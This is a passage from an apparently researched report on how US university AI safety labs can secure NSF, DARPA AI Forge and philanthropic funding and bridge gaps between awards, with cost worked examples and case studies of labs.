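NSF already has two kinds of small award, RAPID and EAGER, that usually need no outside review. Since December 2025 it has also loosened the review of ordinary proposals and promised more short grants with quick decisions. These changes could shorten the middle of the wait, but NSF has not yet shown by how much, and none of them is specifically for AI safety. AI Forge, which NSF developed with the defence research agency DARPA, is the closest thing to a successor to SLES. Its projects can be large, but they last only a year and must serve national security.

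### How RAPID and EAGER work

RAPID is for research that can't wait, such as collecting data after a disaster. EAGER is for early, untested ideas that could change a field but might well fail. *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (NSF notice 26-200, 2025) raised the maximum award for each by $100,000, to $300,000 over one year for RAPID and $400,000 over two years for EAGER.

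Both ceilings include indirect costs. At a university that charges 60 per cent on all direct costs, the largest EAGER award leaves $250,000 for research and the largest RAPID award $187,500. NSF also expects the budget to fit the project and to resemble those of similar grants, so a lab may not get the maximum.

The PI starts with a concept outline, a short summary of the idea. According to Brigham Young University, the outline names the researchers and the parts of NSF that might be interested, and explains how the idea meets any special criteria for that type of award. A program officer reads it and emails the PI to say whether they may submit a full proposal. Under *Chapter I* of NSF's proposal guide, which covers the steps before submission, a full proposal that needs this permission must include the email. Permission doesn't guarantee an award, but even a refusal is useful, because the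 PI has spent a few days on the idea instead of waiting six months for a rejection.

The project description in a full proposal can be at most five pages for RAPID and eight for EAGER. The program officer normally reviews the proposal without outside experts, so NSF doesn't have to recruit reviewers or arrange a panel. If the program officer recommends funding, the division director and the grants office still have to approve it in the usual way.

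NSF does not appear to publish separate decision times for RAPID or EAGER proposals. Suppose a program officer takes two weeks to answer the outline and the lab takes two weeks to write the proposal. If the division director approves it a month later and the grants office takes its recent average of ten days, the award arrives about ten weeks after the first email. But program officers have no deadline for answering an outline. Outside experts help read ordinary proposals, while a RAPID or EAGER proposal may have to wait for one very busy person.

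### Which AI safety projects fit

Monmouth University's *The National Science Foundation*, a newsletter from its grants office, lists cyber incidents and sudden scientific opportunities among the reasons for a RAPID grant, along with natural disasters and pandemics. An AI safety lab would have the strongest case if it needed evidence that was about to disappear. For example, a hospital might be due to delete its records of an AI system's dangerous errors in two months, or a company might be about to withdraw a model that the lab needs to compare with its successor. Arguing that AI is advancing quickly probably isn't enough, since almost any AI researcher could say the same.

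EAGER suits a first test of an unusual idea. For example, a lab might want to test whether a model's internal activity reveals that it is pursuing a hidden goal. An ordinary panel might ask for early results that the lab has no money to produce, but an EAGER proposal may not need much preliminary data. If the method works on a small model, the lab can use the result in a larger proposal.

In *NSF Quietly Raised RAPID To $300,000 And EAGER To $400,000* (Almeida, 2026), the grants company Granted AI promotes RAPID and EAGER as a backup for stalled ordinary proposals. This could be poor advice for many labs, because NSF does not offer EAGER for projects that suit an ordinary call. For instance, a lab that wants to extend its own published benchmark would struggle to describe the work as untested. It could still propose a different, riskier part of the project.

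NSF can also invite RAPID and EAGER proposals on a particular subject by publishing a letter to researchers (NSF, 2021). A letter on AI safety would let labs know that NSF welcomes their outlines, and it should take much less work than repeating SLES, which reportedly took about a year to negotiate.

### What the review reforms could speed up

In December 2025 NSF cut the minimum number of reviews for most full proposals from three to two. NSF staff can write one of the two, so a proposal may need only one outside review. This could shorten the time a program officer spends finding experts and waiting for the slowest one. If each expert has an independent 70 per cent chance of replying on time, the chance that three experts all do so is 34 per cent.

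The saving may be smaller in practice. Proposals averaged about four reviews in 2021, when the minimum was three, so program officers often wanted more than the rules required. An internal review also takes time from staff who are already overworked. The change doesn't shorten the wait for a target date or reduce the paperwork after a decision.

Making panels optional could save more time, especially in computing, where panels alone reviewed nine in ten NSF proposals in 2021. Program officers now convene a panel only when they need help deciding, according to Granted AI's *NSF Cuts Grant Solicitations in Half and Overhauls Peer Review*. Without a panel, a proposal's review can finish as soon as its reviewers reply. The program officer may still hold a good proposal to compare it with others, because the budget won't cover them all.

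If NSF dropped the two target dates from its main computing call, a lab could avoid an average wait of about three months before review begins. But a program officer who still used panels would have to collect enough proposals for each one, so the lab would wait after applying instead. Dropping the dates would therefore save much more time if NSF rarely used panels.

In September 2026 Stone promised to experiment with two further methods. One is distributed review, in which applicants usually review each other's proposals. If 100 labs apply and each PI reviews four other proposals, NSF gets 400 reviews, or four per proposal, without recruiting anyone. It can also make punctual reviews a condition of applying. This should help in a new field where reviewers are hard to find. But many AI safety researchers have worked together, and applicants may be tempted to mark down their rivals, so a program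 officer would still have to check for conflicts of interest and odd scores.

The other method is the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might reject. It mainly changes which projects win, because reviewers still have to complete the review. But it could save a lab a lot of time if an unusual proposal wins on the first attempt, since a lab that has to resubmit may wait well over a year from its first application to an award. However, Wang's study of conference papers found that papers with one enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random, which is a reason for caution.

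It will probably be some time before anyone knows which of these methods work. On 8 October 2026 NSF announced an Office of Metascience to test new ways of reviewing and funding research and publish what it learns. It had not yet advertised for someone to lead the office.

### More power for program officers

With fewer outside reviews, more depends on the program officer. NSF describes the result as "substantially more individual discretion", as quoted by Granted AI. Monmouth University's grants office worries that fewer differing views will balance each other in a review, and that an internal reviewer will give more weight to NSF's priorities. It also expects NSF to favour clear proposals that fit a programme over speculative ones. This could be difficult for AI safety labs because NSF's main computing call has no programme specifically for their subject.

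Rejected labs may also get less feedback to use in their next application, even if decisions come no sooner. Granted AI reports that panel summaries are now only three to five sentences long.

*NSF Cut Required Reviews From Three to Two* (Almeida, 2026) reports that NSF presented the changes as a way to give its staff more flexibility while they dealt with a backlog and heavy job losses. Stone calls the agency's merit review the gold standard and says the new experiments will still require every funded proposal to be scientifically rigorous. He argues that letting reviewers use their own judgement should attract better reviewers and rescue good ideas that divide a committee.

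The rules do give officials more power, as critics say, but program officers could already turn down proposals with excellent reviews. Reviewers struggle to rank strong proposals, so a well-informed program officer may choose about as well as a panel when the decision is close. Political interference is the greater risk. If the White House gives its appointees a say in awards, as it proposed in May 2026, an applicant with one outside review will have less independent evidence against an unfair rejection than an applicant with four.

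### Short grants and recent calls

In his September statement, Stone also promised more short grants, with rapid decisions and applications of only a few pages. These would build on RAPID and EAGER, and could remove the review panel and much of the work of applying. He did not say how many days a rapid decision would take. In the same statement, he promised more awards of five years or longer, which would let labs apply less often but would not speed up any single decision.

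The 12 calls NSF opened in August include both long awards and quick, short ones. NSF doesn't mention AI safety in any of its summaries of the calls. Expeditions in Computing, the only one from the computing directorate, is a poor match for a lab that needs one postdoc. Some technical projects might fit other calls. A lab that tries to prove limits on how a learning system can behave could consider the mathematics call, and one that works on safe hardware or control could consider the engineering call that covers computing systems.

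NSF may not have the money for awards even when a call is open. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the August awards depended on Congress's annual budget (*NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*).

The AI calls NSF has issued since September are no more relevant to most safety work. One call, under its X-Labs programme, is for teams to build AI for robots, sensors and other physical systems. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call* gives a deadline of 7 January 2027. Winning teams get up to $1.5 million for a first phase of 9 to 12 months, and the best can then receive up to $50 million a year as they meet agreed milestones. A robotics lab interested in safety might join such a team, but NSF wants reusable technology and full-time organisations. NSF also offered up to $100,000 per existing award to help school students enter a national AI competition,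 according to MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026).

Some labs may be able to get NSF money from an institute that already has it. TRAILS, a group of four universities that studies trustworthy AI, has $20 million from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2026 it gave five teams between $40,000 and $160,000 each (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). One project aims to make autonomous drones safer. The teams came from the four member universities, so this route is little help to labs elsewhere.

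### AI Forge

In June 2026 NSF and DARPA, which funds high-risk research for the US military, announced AI Forge, a program they developed with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA (2026) argues that companies have little reason to work on some problems that matter to defence and intelligence agencies, because the solutions won't make money soon. AI Forge pays universities to work on these problems and gives the universities access to powerful models and computing.

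Eight AI companies and more than 15 chief AI officers from defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the first 15 research challenges. These covered three subjects that are central to technical AI safety:

- **Interpretability:** helping people understand what an AI system does and why.
- **Control:** finding strong evidence that a system stays within set limits, and keeping people in charge of more capable systems later.
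- **Adversarial robustness:** making systems work properly when someone deliberately attacks them.

The third is a clear change from SLES, which excluded research on attacks. For the second cycle, the organisers replaced the 15 challenges with nine and added a fourth subject, AI assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. New challenges include checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts and controlling AI systems that carry out research by themselves.

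These subjects are much closer to AI safety researchers' concerns than most SLES projects were. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommended the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. Some researchers, though, may not want to work for the military.

For a lab, getting AI Forge money is very different from getting an NSF grant. A non-profit, Riverside Research, sends the call to universities that have joined the programme's forum, and each can respond with an abstract of up to five pages. The programme's Governing Council invites some of the teams to present their projects at a Pitch Day, then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university. The table uses the first-cycle rules from *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website.

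| | Future Computing Research | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on applications | Two per researcher in 12 months | One per university in each cycle |
| First document | Full proposal | Five-page abstract |
| Who chooses | Program officer, after review | Governing Council, after a Pitch Day |
| Agreement | NSF grant | Subcontract with Riverside Research |
| Maximum award | $1 million | $1.5 million, with computing provided separately |
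| Maximum length | Four years | 12 months |
| When to apply | Any time, with two target dates a year | When a cycle opens, about every six months |

The programme began quickly. DARPA asked universities for information on 1 June, received nearly 130 responses, and had closed the first cycle by late August. DARPA also wants to settle contracts fast. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), it asked each university whether the university had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection and, if not, what had caused the delays. The question is sensible because a university's lawyers may object to terms on publication or intellectual property.

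But no one has yet measured how long it takes to get from submitting an abstract to receiving money. GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The organisers promised to publish the next schedule on 23 October. A lab that misses a cycle could wait about six months for another, much as it would for an NSF target date.

The programme evaluates only the first valid abstract it receives from each institution, so if several labs want to apply, university administrators have to choose between them. This extra stage takes time. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026), for example, set an internal deadline six days before DARPA's, even though DARPA was only collecting information. A researcher who isn't chosen can still join another university's team.

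Only US citizens and permanent residents can be PIs or co-PIs. Other foreign researchers can take part, but they need approval before the pitch stage. These rules could be a serious obstacle for labs that rely on international students and postdocs. The PI must spend at least 20 per cent of their time on the project. The programme expects teams to release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

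AI Forge may pay for more safety research than SLES did. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a US government press release copied in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, lists $40 million for AI Forge, twice what NSF planned to spend on SLES. The full amount would pay for about 26 projects of $1.5 million each, though the release does not specify how many years the money covers.

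A one-year project suits a lab that already has the right people. A lab that needs four months to hire a postdoc after the contract starts loses a third of its project time. It can apply again in a later cycle, but the organisers revise the challenges every six months, so the next call may not cover the work it has just begun.

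## How can a lab pay its people while NSF decides?

The easiest way to keep people employed during a long NSF review is usually to extend an existing award that still has money in it. The university can also let the lab start spending up to 90 days before a new award begins, but the university pays if the award never comes. Bridge funds, teaching posts and small philanthropic grants can cover some of the remaining gap. A lab may hold philanthropic and NSF money at the same time if it discloses both and each pays for different work.

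The NSF limits in the table come from *Chapter VI* (managing awards) and *Chapter X* (allowable costs) of the agency's policy guide.

| Option | Who approves it | Timing | What it can cover | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First no-cost extension | University | Tell NSF at least 10 days before the award ends | Up to 12 months, from unspent money | There is no money left |
| Later no-cost extension | NSF | Ask at least 45 days before the award ends | More time, from unspent money | NSF sees no exceptional reason |
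| Supplement | NSF | Ask at least two months before the lab needs the money | A small amount and up to six months | The original project is already finished |
| Pre-award spending, usually through an advance account | University | As fast as the university's own procedure | Costs from the 90 days before the start date | The award is late, smaller than expected or never comes |
| University bridge fund | Department, school or research office | Varies | Varies | Too many labs need help at once |
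| Teaching post | Department | Usually before a term starts | A student's stipend, and often tuition | The student has less time for research |
| Small philanthropic grant | Funder, then university | Weeks to months | Typically below $150,000 from the Transformative AI Fund | The funder says no, or the university is slow to accept the terms |

### Extending an existing award

A no-cost extension gives a lab more time to spend the rest of an award. The university can approve the first one itself and only has to notify NSF and explain the reason. Columbia University's *No Cost Extensions* requires PIs to send the notice through a project officer in its grants office, so it makes sense to start well before NSF's ten-day limit.

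The extension helps only while the money lasts. Suppose an award ends on 31 August with $40,000 left, and a postdoc costs $7,500 a month in salary and benefits. At a university that charges 60 per cent for indirect costs, the total is $12,000 a month. The money runs out around 10 December, even if the extension lasts until the following August.

The postdoc also has to keep working on the old project. NSF does not allow an extension merely to use up a balance, and the lab can't spend the money on the new project it has proposed. An award with no money left can't be extended, so a PI who expects a gap should plan for it perhaps a year ahead. NSF generally lets universities move money between budget categories if the project needs it, so the lab may be able to skip buying equipment it can do without and keep the money for pay.

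If 12 months is not enough, the university has to ask NSF for more and show exceptional circumstances. The request must include an estimate of the remaining money and a plan for how the lab will use it. A program officer decides the first such request, and a grants officer decides any later ones. NSF warns universities not to take on new costs after the end date in the hope of approval.

The law also limits how long anyone can keep extending a grant. The money can be spent only until the end of the fifth fiscal year after NSF's deadline for committing it. For example, if NSF had to commit the money by 30 September 2024, nobody can spend it after 30 September 2029.

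A supplement adds new money, but NSF gives this kind of supplement only in unusual circumstances and only to finish the original work. A program officer can recommend a small supplement without outside review, while a larger one needs reviewers and could take much longer. NSF doesn't define "small" in dollars, so a PI should ask the program officer before writing the request. A lab might have a good case if a computing cluster failure delayed its experiments, but probably not if it has finished its project and only wants to keep its postdoc. NSF also refuses supplements to cover pay rises or higher indirect costs.

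Other supplements must be spent on a set purpose, so they rarely help a lab cover a funding gap. One example is the supplement for school AI competitions, which MeriTalk reports is worth up to 20 per cent of the original award.

Occasionally a program officer recommends up to two more years of funding so that an especially creative researcher can try riskier ideas. The officer normally starts this process, and the PI hears a year before the award ends. These extensions generally go to awards that NSF pays in yearly instalments. Such awards should become less common now that NSF mostly pays the full amount at the start.

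Yearly instalments can also cause a gap, because NSF releases the next one only after a program officer approves the lab's annual report. A PI who submits the report late may delay everyone's pay. The university can keep paying people in the meantime at its own risk, and the 90-day limit on early spending does not apply here.

### Spending before the award starts

A university may let a lab spend money in the 90 days before an NSF award begins and charge it to the award later. The university has to document its approval under its own rules, and the early spending must be necessary to run the project effectively and economically. The university needs to ask NSF to approve any earlier spending.

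The 90 days count back from the award's start date, which NSF normally sets on the 1st or 15th of a month. If an award starts on 1 May 2027, the lab can charge a postdoc's pay from 31 January. But suppose the lab hires someone on 31 January and NSF then sets the start date at 1 July. The 90 days now begin on 2 April, and the university can't charge about the first two months of pay to the award unless NSF agrees to a longer period.

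Spending before an award starts doesn't increase the budget, so a lab that uses three months' worth of a three-year budget in advance will run out about three months early unless it saves elsewhere.

Universities often handle early spending through an advance account, which they open before the award arrives. Someone has to guarantee the account, and under UNT Health's *Advance/Late Spending*, the PI's department or school pays if the award does not come through or the sponsor refuses the costs. How quickly a lab gets an account may therefore depend mostly on how quickly its department accepts the risk.

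An advance account can also help when a foundation has approved a grant but its lawyers and the university's are still negotiating the terms. NSF's 90-day rule doesn't apply to foundation money, so the lab should get the foundation's written agreement to pay costs incurred before the grant's start date.

### Hiring on a program officer's word

An NSF program officer, however confident, can only recommend an award. A grants officer has to commit the money, and NSF warns that anyone who makes "financial or personnel commitments" before a grants officer has signed does so at their own risk.

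The program officer's view is still useful. Suppose the university thinks a recommended proposal has a 95 per cent chance of becoming an award. Hiring a postdoc three months early at $7,500 a month would put $22,500 at risk, with an expected loss of about $1,100. That could be a sensible price for keeping someone who knows the project well. But a department with little spare money has to be ready to pay the full $22,500, and it may owe much more if the postdoc's contract lasts a year.

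NSF can also make a smaller award than the university expected, and it does not owe the difference. The timing has become harder to predict too. In 2026, some universities' proposals were delayed by an average of 91 days, slightly longer than the period that pre-award spending can cover.

A university can protect itself by making a job offer conditional on the award. This moves the risk to the postdoc, who may have turned down another job or moved to a new country.

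### Help from the university

Many universities offer bridge funding to carry labs between awards. They usually want evidence that new funding is likely, such as a pending proposal or good reviews for one that narrowly failed, because otherwise the money may only postpone a layoff. Amounts, conditions and waiting times differ so much between universities, and even between departments, that a PI needs to ask locally, well before the old award ends.

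A lab mainly needs to estimate how long the gap might last. In the NIH study of funding gaps, the median was 88 days, so three months of bridge funding would have fully covered slightly more than half of them. For a postdoc at $7,500 a month, three months would cost $22,500. If NSF rejects the proposal and the lab has to resubmit, the money may arrive 14 months or more after the first application, and paying the same postdoc for 14 months would cost $105,000. A modest bridge fund is therefore much more useful when an award is late than when a proposal is rejected.

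Bridge funds are also likely to be least dependable when NSF makes far fewer awards across all of science, as it did in fiscal 2026, because many labs at the same university will run short and need them at once.

The department may be able to offer PhD students a teaching post, which usually pays the stipend for a term and often covers tuition. Departments tend to fill these posts before the term starts, so a PI who learns in October that an award is late may have to wait until January. The student also loses research time. If teaching takes 20 hours of a 40-hour week, an experiment that needed two months of full-time work will take four. Postdocs and engineers don't normally qualify for these posts, so the lab may keep its students but still lose its most experienced staff.

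### Holding philanthropic and NSF money together

A small philanthropic grant can sometimes arrive within weeks, but a funder would probably rather pay for a useful experiment than cover a gap in someone's salary. The lab therefore needs a separate piece of work that the postdoc can do while NSF decides.

NSF does not forbid a lab from paying its people with another grant while NSF decides, but researchers must disclose their other funding, which NSF calls current and pending support. Lehigh University's *Important Reminder NSF Current Pending Other Support and Foreign Component Disclosures* (2026) says this includes everything available to support a person's research, whether or not it has a monetary value. Donated equipment and staff also count. Researchers have to list applications as well as awards, so a pending request to the Transformative AI Fund belongs on the list. According to Stanford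 University's *NSF Current and Pending Support Resources*, NSF uses the information to check that researchers have enough time and that their projects do not overlap.

If a student or postdoc with an outside fellowship will help with the proposed project, Stanford University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Disclosure FAQs* tells the PI to describe them in the proposal's section on facilities and other resources.

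The reporting rules for gifts are less clear. Utah Valley University's *FAQs of Current Pending Support* (2020) tells researchers not to report true gifts. But a university may classify a philanthropic grant as a gift even when the funder has a particular project in mind and the PI plans to spend months on it. Such a grant looks a lot like research support, so a lab would be wise to ask its research office before leaving the grant off its list of current and pending support.

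Two funders can't pay for the same thing. University of Oregon's *Current Pending Support* bars overlap in the science or the budget, and bars anyone from committing more than 100 per cent of their time. A postdoc can spend 60 per cent of their time on an NSF project and 40 per cent on a foundation's, with each funder paying its share, but the lab can't charge 60 per cent to both.

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Promising Practices NSF Award Management* (2024) lists wrongly allocated expenses among the most frequent audit findings. If NSF rejects a cost after an audit, the university may have to cover it from other funds, long after the postdoc has left.

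A lab can usually ask two funders to support the same work as long as it tells both. If both agree to fund it, the lab has to change one of the projects before taking the money. It should not let NSF pay for an experiment that a foundation has already covered and then spend the money it saves on something else.

NSF also generally bars voluntary committed cost sharing, meaning that a university can't promise money in its proposal that NSF hasn't asked for, according to NSF's *Cost sharing*. A lab with a $100,000 philanthropic grant must disclose the grant but can't offer it as a contribution to make its NSF proposal more attractive. The ban applied even to SLES, which combined government and philanthropic money. A few programmes, including Engineering Research Centers, require cost sharing, but a lab applying for an ordinary research award is unlikely to fall under this exception.

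### Dividing a project

The safest way to divide a project is to give each funder its own question and results. Suppose a lab wants to know how well people can check an AI system's answers to problems they could not solve themselves.

| | Philanthropic grant | NSF award |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does one checking method work on one kind of problem? | When does the method work, and why does it fail? |
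| Work | A pilot with 40 people and one model | Larger experiments with several models, and a theory to explain the results |
| Result | A dataset and a short paper | A general method and several papers |
| Postdoc's time | Mainly before the NSF award starts | Mainly afterwards |

The pilot is worth doing even if NSF rejects the proposal. The lab can mention the pilot in the NSF proposal as related work but should leave the pilot's costs out of the budget. If the NSF award comes before the pilot is finished, the postdoc could split their time between the two projects and record how much goes to each.

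Two grants that both paid for "a postdoc to study AI oversight" would be much harder to defend. Even if the lab did nothing wrong, neither it nor an auditor could easily tell which grant covered which months. Dividing the work only by date has a similar weakness, because both funders would be paying for the same task if the NSF award started early.

### Indirect costs and the university's consent

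NSF generally pays a university's negotiated indirect cost rate and fixes it for the life of the award. Its program staff are not allowed to suggest that a PI ask for less. Coefficient Giving caps indirect costs for universities at 10 per cent of direct costs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's guidance for its 2026 rounds sets no rate, so a lab should agree on one with its university before writing a budget, and check that the fund will accept it.

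The table shows how far a $150,000 grant goes if the rate applies to all direct costs.

| Indirect cost rate | Left for research | University's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent, as on some NSF awards | $93,750 | $56,250 |
| 15 per cent, the Harvard arts and sciences faculty's minimum on foundation awards | $130,435 | $19,565 |
| 10 per cent, Coefficient Giving's limit | $136,364 | $13,636 |

A PI will prefer an overhead rate of 10 per cent. But the university still has to run the building, check the accounts and review any research on people, so it must cover more of those costs from other income. It may also worry that if it accepts a low rate once, other funders will ask for the same. Some universities therefore refuse grants with low rates unless a senior administrator approves an exception.

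That approval can delay the money even when the funder decides quickly. If nobody has agreed who will pay the difference between the university's minimum rate and the funder's limit, the grant account may stay unopened while the lab and its department argue. A PI can save time by requesting an exception before applying, or at least while the funder is deciding.

A gift avoids much of this, although some universities put a separate charge on gifts. But the lab can't call funding a gift just because it's convenient. The pilot in the example above would need an ethics board's approval, which rules out a gift at the University of Michigan. Funding for a pilot that only tested models could count as a gift if the funder wanted nothing specific in return.

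Gift money is especially useful for covering funding gaps because it often has no end date, and donors don't usually ask for unspent money back. A lab can keep some in reserve in case an award is late, as long as this fits the donor's purpose.

### Which NSF rules apply now

NSF is about to replace its Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide (PAPPG) with a new Guidance on Financial Assistance. The PAPPG was still in force on 3 December 2026, when NSF posted *Accelerated Bachelor's to PhD (AccelPhD)*, a call that requires applicants to follow the guide and its supplements.

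The current edition is PAPPG 24-1. NSF's December 2025 supplement, which reduced the number of reviews, did not change the chapters on extensions and pre-award spending. A second supplement, in effect since 22 January 2026, mainly concerns public access to research, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*.

NSF published a draft of the new guide in June 2026. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) said the government's approval for the existing paperwork would expire on 30 November, but the December call shows that NSF kept using the old guide after that. In slides about the draft, NSF (2026) said it aimed to issue the final version in early or mid fiscal 2027, which began in October. The new guide could therefore come out while a proposal submitted in September 2026 is still under review.

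NSF received more than 3,000 comments and published a revised draft in October, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 scientific societies. The revision stops program officers from pressing applicants to accept less than their negotiated indirect cost rate. It also no longer lists "changes in priorities" as a reason to end an award, but FASEB notes that federal rules still let an agency end an award for that reason if the award's terms allow it. NSF could still stop an award immediately to protect "the government's interest," a term the draft does not define.

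Separate changes may come from the White House budget office, which proposed new grant rules for the whole government in May. Congress has blocked it from finishing them until at least 11 December 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). NSF has said it will wait for the final rules before changing its own to match.

The award notice is the best place to start for a lab that already has an award. If the notice refers to a section of the PAPPG, that section is part of the award's terms, so a new version of the guide may not immediately change the rules for an extension. For a new award, the university should check which version applies before it approves any early spending.

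## In what order should a lab seek the two kinds of money?

A lab with people to pay should usually apply to NSF and to a faster funder at the same time. If the idea is new, a lab can start with a small grant and apply to NSF once it has results, but this takes too long for a postdoc whose contract is about to end. A lab that already has an NSF award can use philanthropic money for what the award doesn't cover. A lab can also run on philanthropy alone, as long as it keeps winning new grants.

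Nobody appears to have surveyed AI safety labs about which kind of grant they apply for first. Funding statements in papers, researchers' CVs and funders' grant lists give some idea, but they record only successful applications, so they miss labs that ran out of money while waiting. A grant's start date also doesn't show when the lab applied.

### A small grant first

A proposal is probably more convincing with early results, and a small grant can pay for them. The PI can also learn from that work, fairly cheaply, that an idea isn't worth three years.

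Daniel Brown, who joined the University of Utah in 2022, seems to have followed this order. Brown's CV lists $140,000 from Open Philanthropy for 2023–24, followed by $439,425 from NSF's SLES programme for 2024–27. The Open Philanthropy grant was for research on verifying that an AI system is aligned with human values, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah — AI Alignment Research*. The NSF project is on a closely related subject, strong guarantees for systems that learn what people want. But Brown had already written a doctoral thesis on safe learning from human behaviour in 2020, and that may have helped the NSF proposal more than the small grant did. Another NSF award, worth $305,523 to Brown, also began in 2023.

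David Bau's lab at Northeastern University, which studies what happens inside language models, also received philanthropic money first, but in much larger amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Bau among the researchers who shared $14.5 million in April 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant that November, and its *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* describes a third grant, for a single postdoc. In May 2024 NSF announced $9 million for the lab to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform that lets researchers inspect large open models as they run. Open Philanthropy also gave the lab its largest grant that year.

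| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Part of $14.5 million | Alignment research |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $562,128 over two years | Interpreting language models |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $116,072 | One postdoc |
| May 2024 | NSF | $9 million over four years | National Deep Inference Fabric |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 over two years | Interpreting language models |

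The NSF award came two years after the first of these grants. By then Open Philanthropy had given the lab at least $678,200, so the lab is not a good example of one quick pilot leading to a federal award.

A small grant can also help an established professor move into the field. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy gave Johns Hopkins University $94,600, mostly so that Anqi Liu could teach fewer courses and prepare for AI safety work (Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts*). This is a fairly safe use of short-term money because Liu's job doesn't depend on the grant.

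Seeking the small grant first is riskier when the lab has to pay a postdoc. Suppose the grant takes three months to arrive and the pilot takes another three. The lab then waits an average of three months for an NSF target date, and the award comes seven months after that. The sequence takes 16 months, and the small grant may cover only four or five of them. The PI can shorten the wait by writing the NSF proposal during the pilot and submitting it with whatever results are ready.

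If the pilot fails, the lab has avoided wasting a large award, but it has no NSF proposal under review and has to start again with a different idea.

### Both at once

A lab that applies to both funders on the same day has both applications under review at once. If it wins the fast grant, it can use the money for a separate piece of work during the NSF review.

Public records leave out application dates, so they don't show which labs had philanthropic and NSF applications under review at the same time. Brown's Open Philanthropy grant and first NSF award at Utah both began in 2023, and Bau received money from both funders in 2024. Either professor might have done this, but these dates don't prove it.

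Past success rates give a rough idea of the odds. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 30 grants for every 100 applications in the year to March 2023, and NSF recently funded about 19 per cent of proposals. If the two decisions were independent, a lab that applied to one funder of each kind would have these chances:

| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both say yes | 6% |
| Only the fast funder says yes | 24% |
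| Only NSF says yes | 13% |
| Both say no | 57% |

Applying to a second fast funder with the same success rate would lower the chance of getting nothing to 40 per cent. The real chance is probably somewhat higher, since a proposal that one funder finds weak is likely to seem weak to the others. The Long-Term Future Fund's applicants also included many individuals, so its success rate may not apply to university labs.

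With these figures, a lab would win both grants only about one time in 17. PIs sometimes worry about this outcome, but a lab that has proposed a different question to each funder can accept both.

The main disadvantage of applying to both at once is that the NSF proposal has to rely on work the lab has already done. If the idea is new and the PI has no results, an early NSF submission may bring little besides reviews. The PI also has to write two applications at the same time, although the fast funder's form is usually much shorter.

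### NSF as the base

Several well-known labs have NSF awards and also receive philanthropic money. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a paper on whether AI models answer better after debating each other, acknowledges two NSF awards supporting Sharon Li's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. It also thanks Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, two military research offices, Google and Amazon. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), by Samuel Bowman of New York University, acknowledges two NSF grants and money from Open Philanthropy and from Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

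NSF funding can support a lab for more than a decade. Scott Niekum, who supervised Brown's PhD, had at least one NSF award at all times from October 2012 to May 2023. Niekum's CV lists six overlapping awards, worth $4.1 million in total, some of them shared with colleagues.

By January 2025, Niekum's lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had support from NSF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a paper on what people's choices between AI behaviours reveal about their goals, lists all three. That September, a three-year NSF award of $599,969 began, for research on what such choices mean. It came from Robust Intelligence, one of the programmes in NSF's main computing call, according to AI Analytics' *RI: Small: Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*. Philanthropic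 money may have helped the lab develop the idea, but NSF was also funding the lab's work throughout.

Li, Niekum and Brown have also had military research money. Many technical labs therefore have options beyond NSF and philanthropy, and army or navy funding may keep a postdoc employed.

A lab that already has NSF funding can use a fast grant for work that would go out of date during a long review, or for an engineer NSF didn't budget for. It may not need philanthropy for computing. Brown's CV lists $48,760 from an NSF pilot scheme that gives researchers access to AI resources, and Bau's platform lets other labs experiment on models too large for their own machines. Arjun Guha, one of the platform's leaders, says in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) that the necessary hardware costs more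 than most labs can afford.

Bau's lab still needed philanthropic money to support team members after it won the NSF award. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), the paper that describes the platform, lists the initials of the team members each funder supported, with six under Open Philanthropy and one under Manifund.

An NSF award can support less research than its total suggests. If a university charges 60 per cent for indirect costs, an award the size of Niekum's leaves about $10,400 a month for research, enough for a postdoc at $7,500 a month but not for a PhD student as well. NSF may also commit a large award in stages. It initially committed $1.6 million of the $9 million for Bau's platform, and had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*.

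A lab with only one NSF award is exposed if NSF terminates that award, as it did many Harvard awards in 2025. Philanthropic money for computing won't necessarily help, because the funder may not let the lab spend it on salaries. Niekum's overlapping awards gave much better protection against an ordinary funding gap, though a university-wide suspension could have stopped several at once. Students with their own fellowships are also safer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* had a coauthor with an NSF graduate fellowship, which didn't depend on either professor winning a grant.

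### Philanthropy alone

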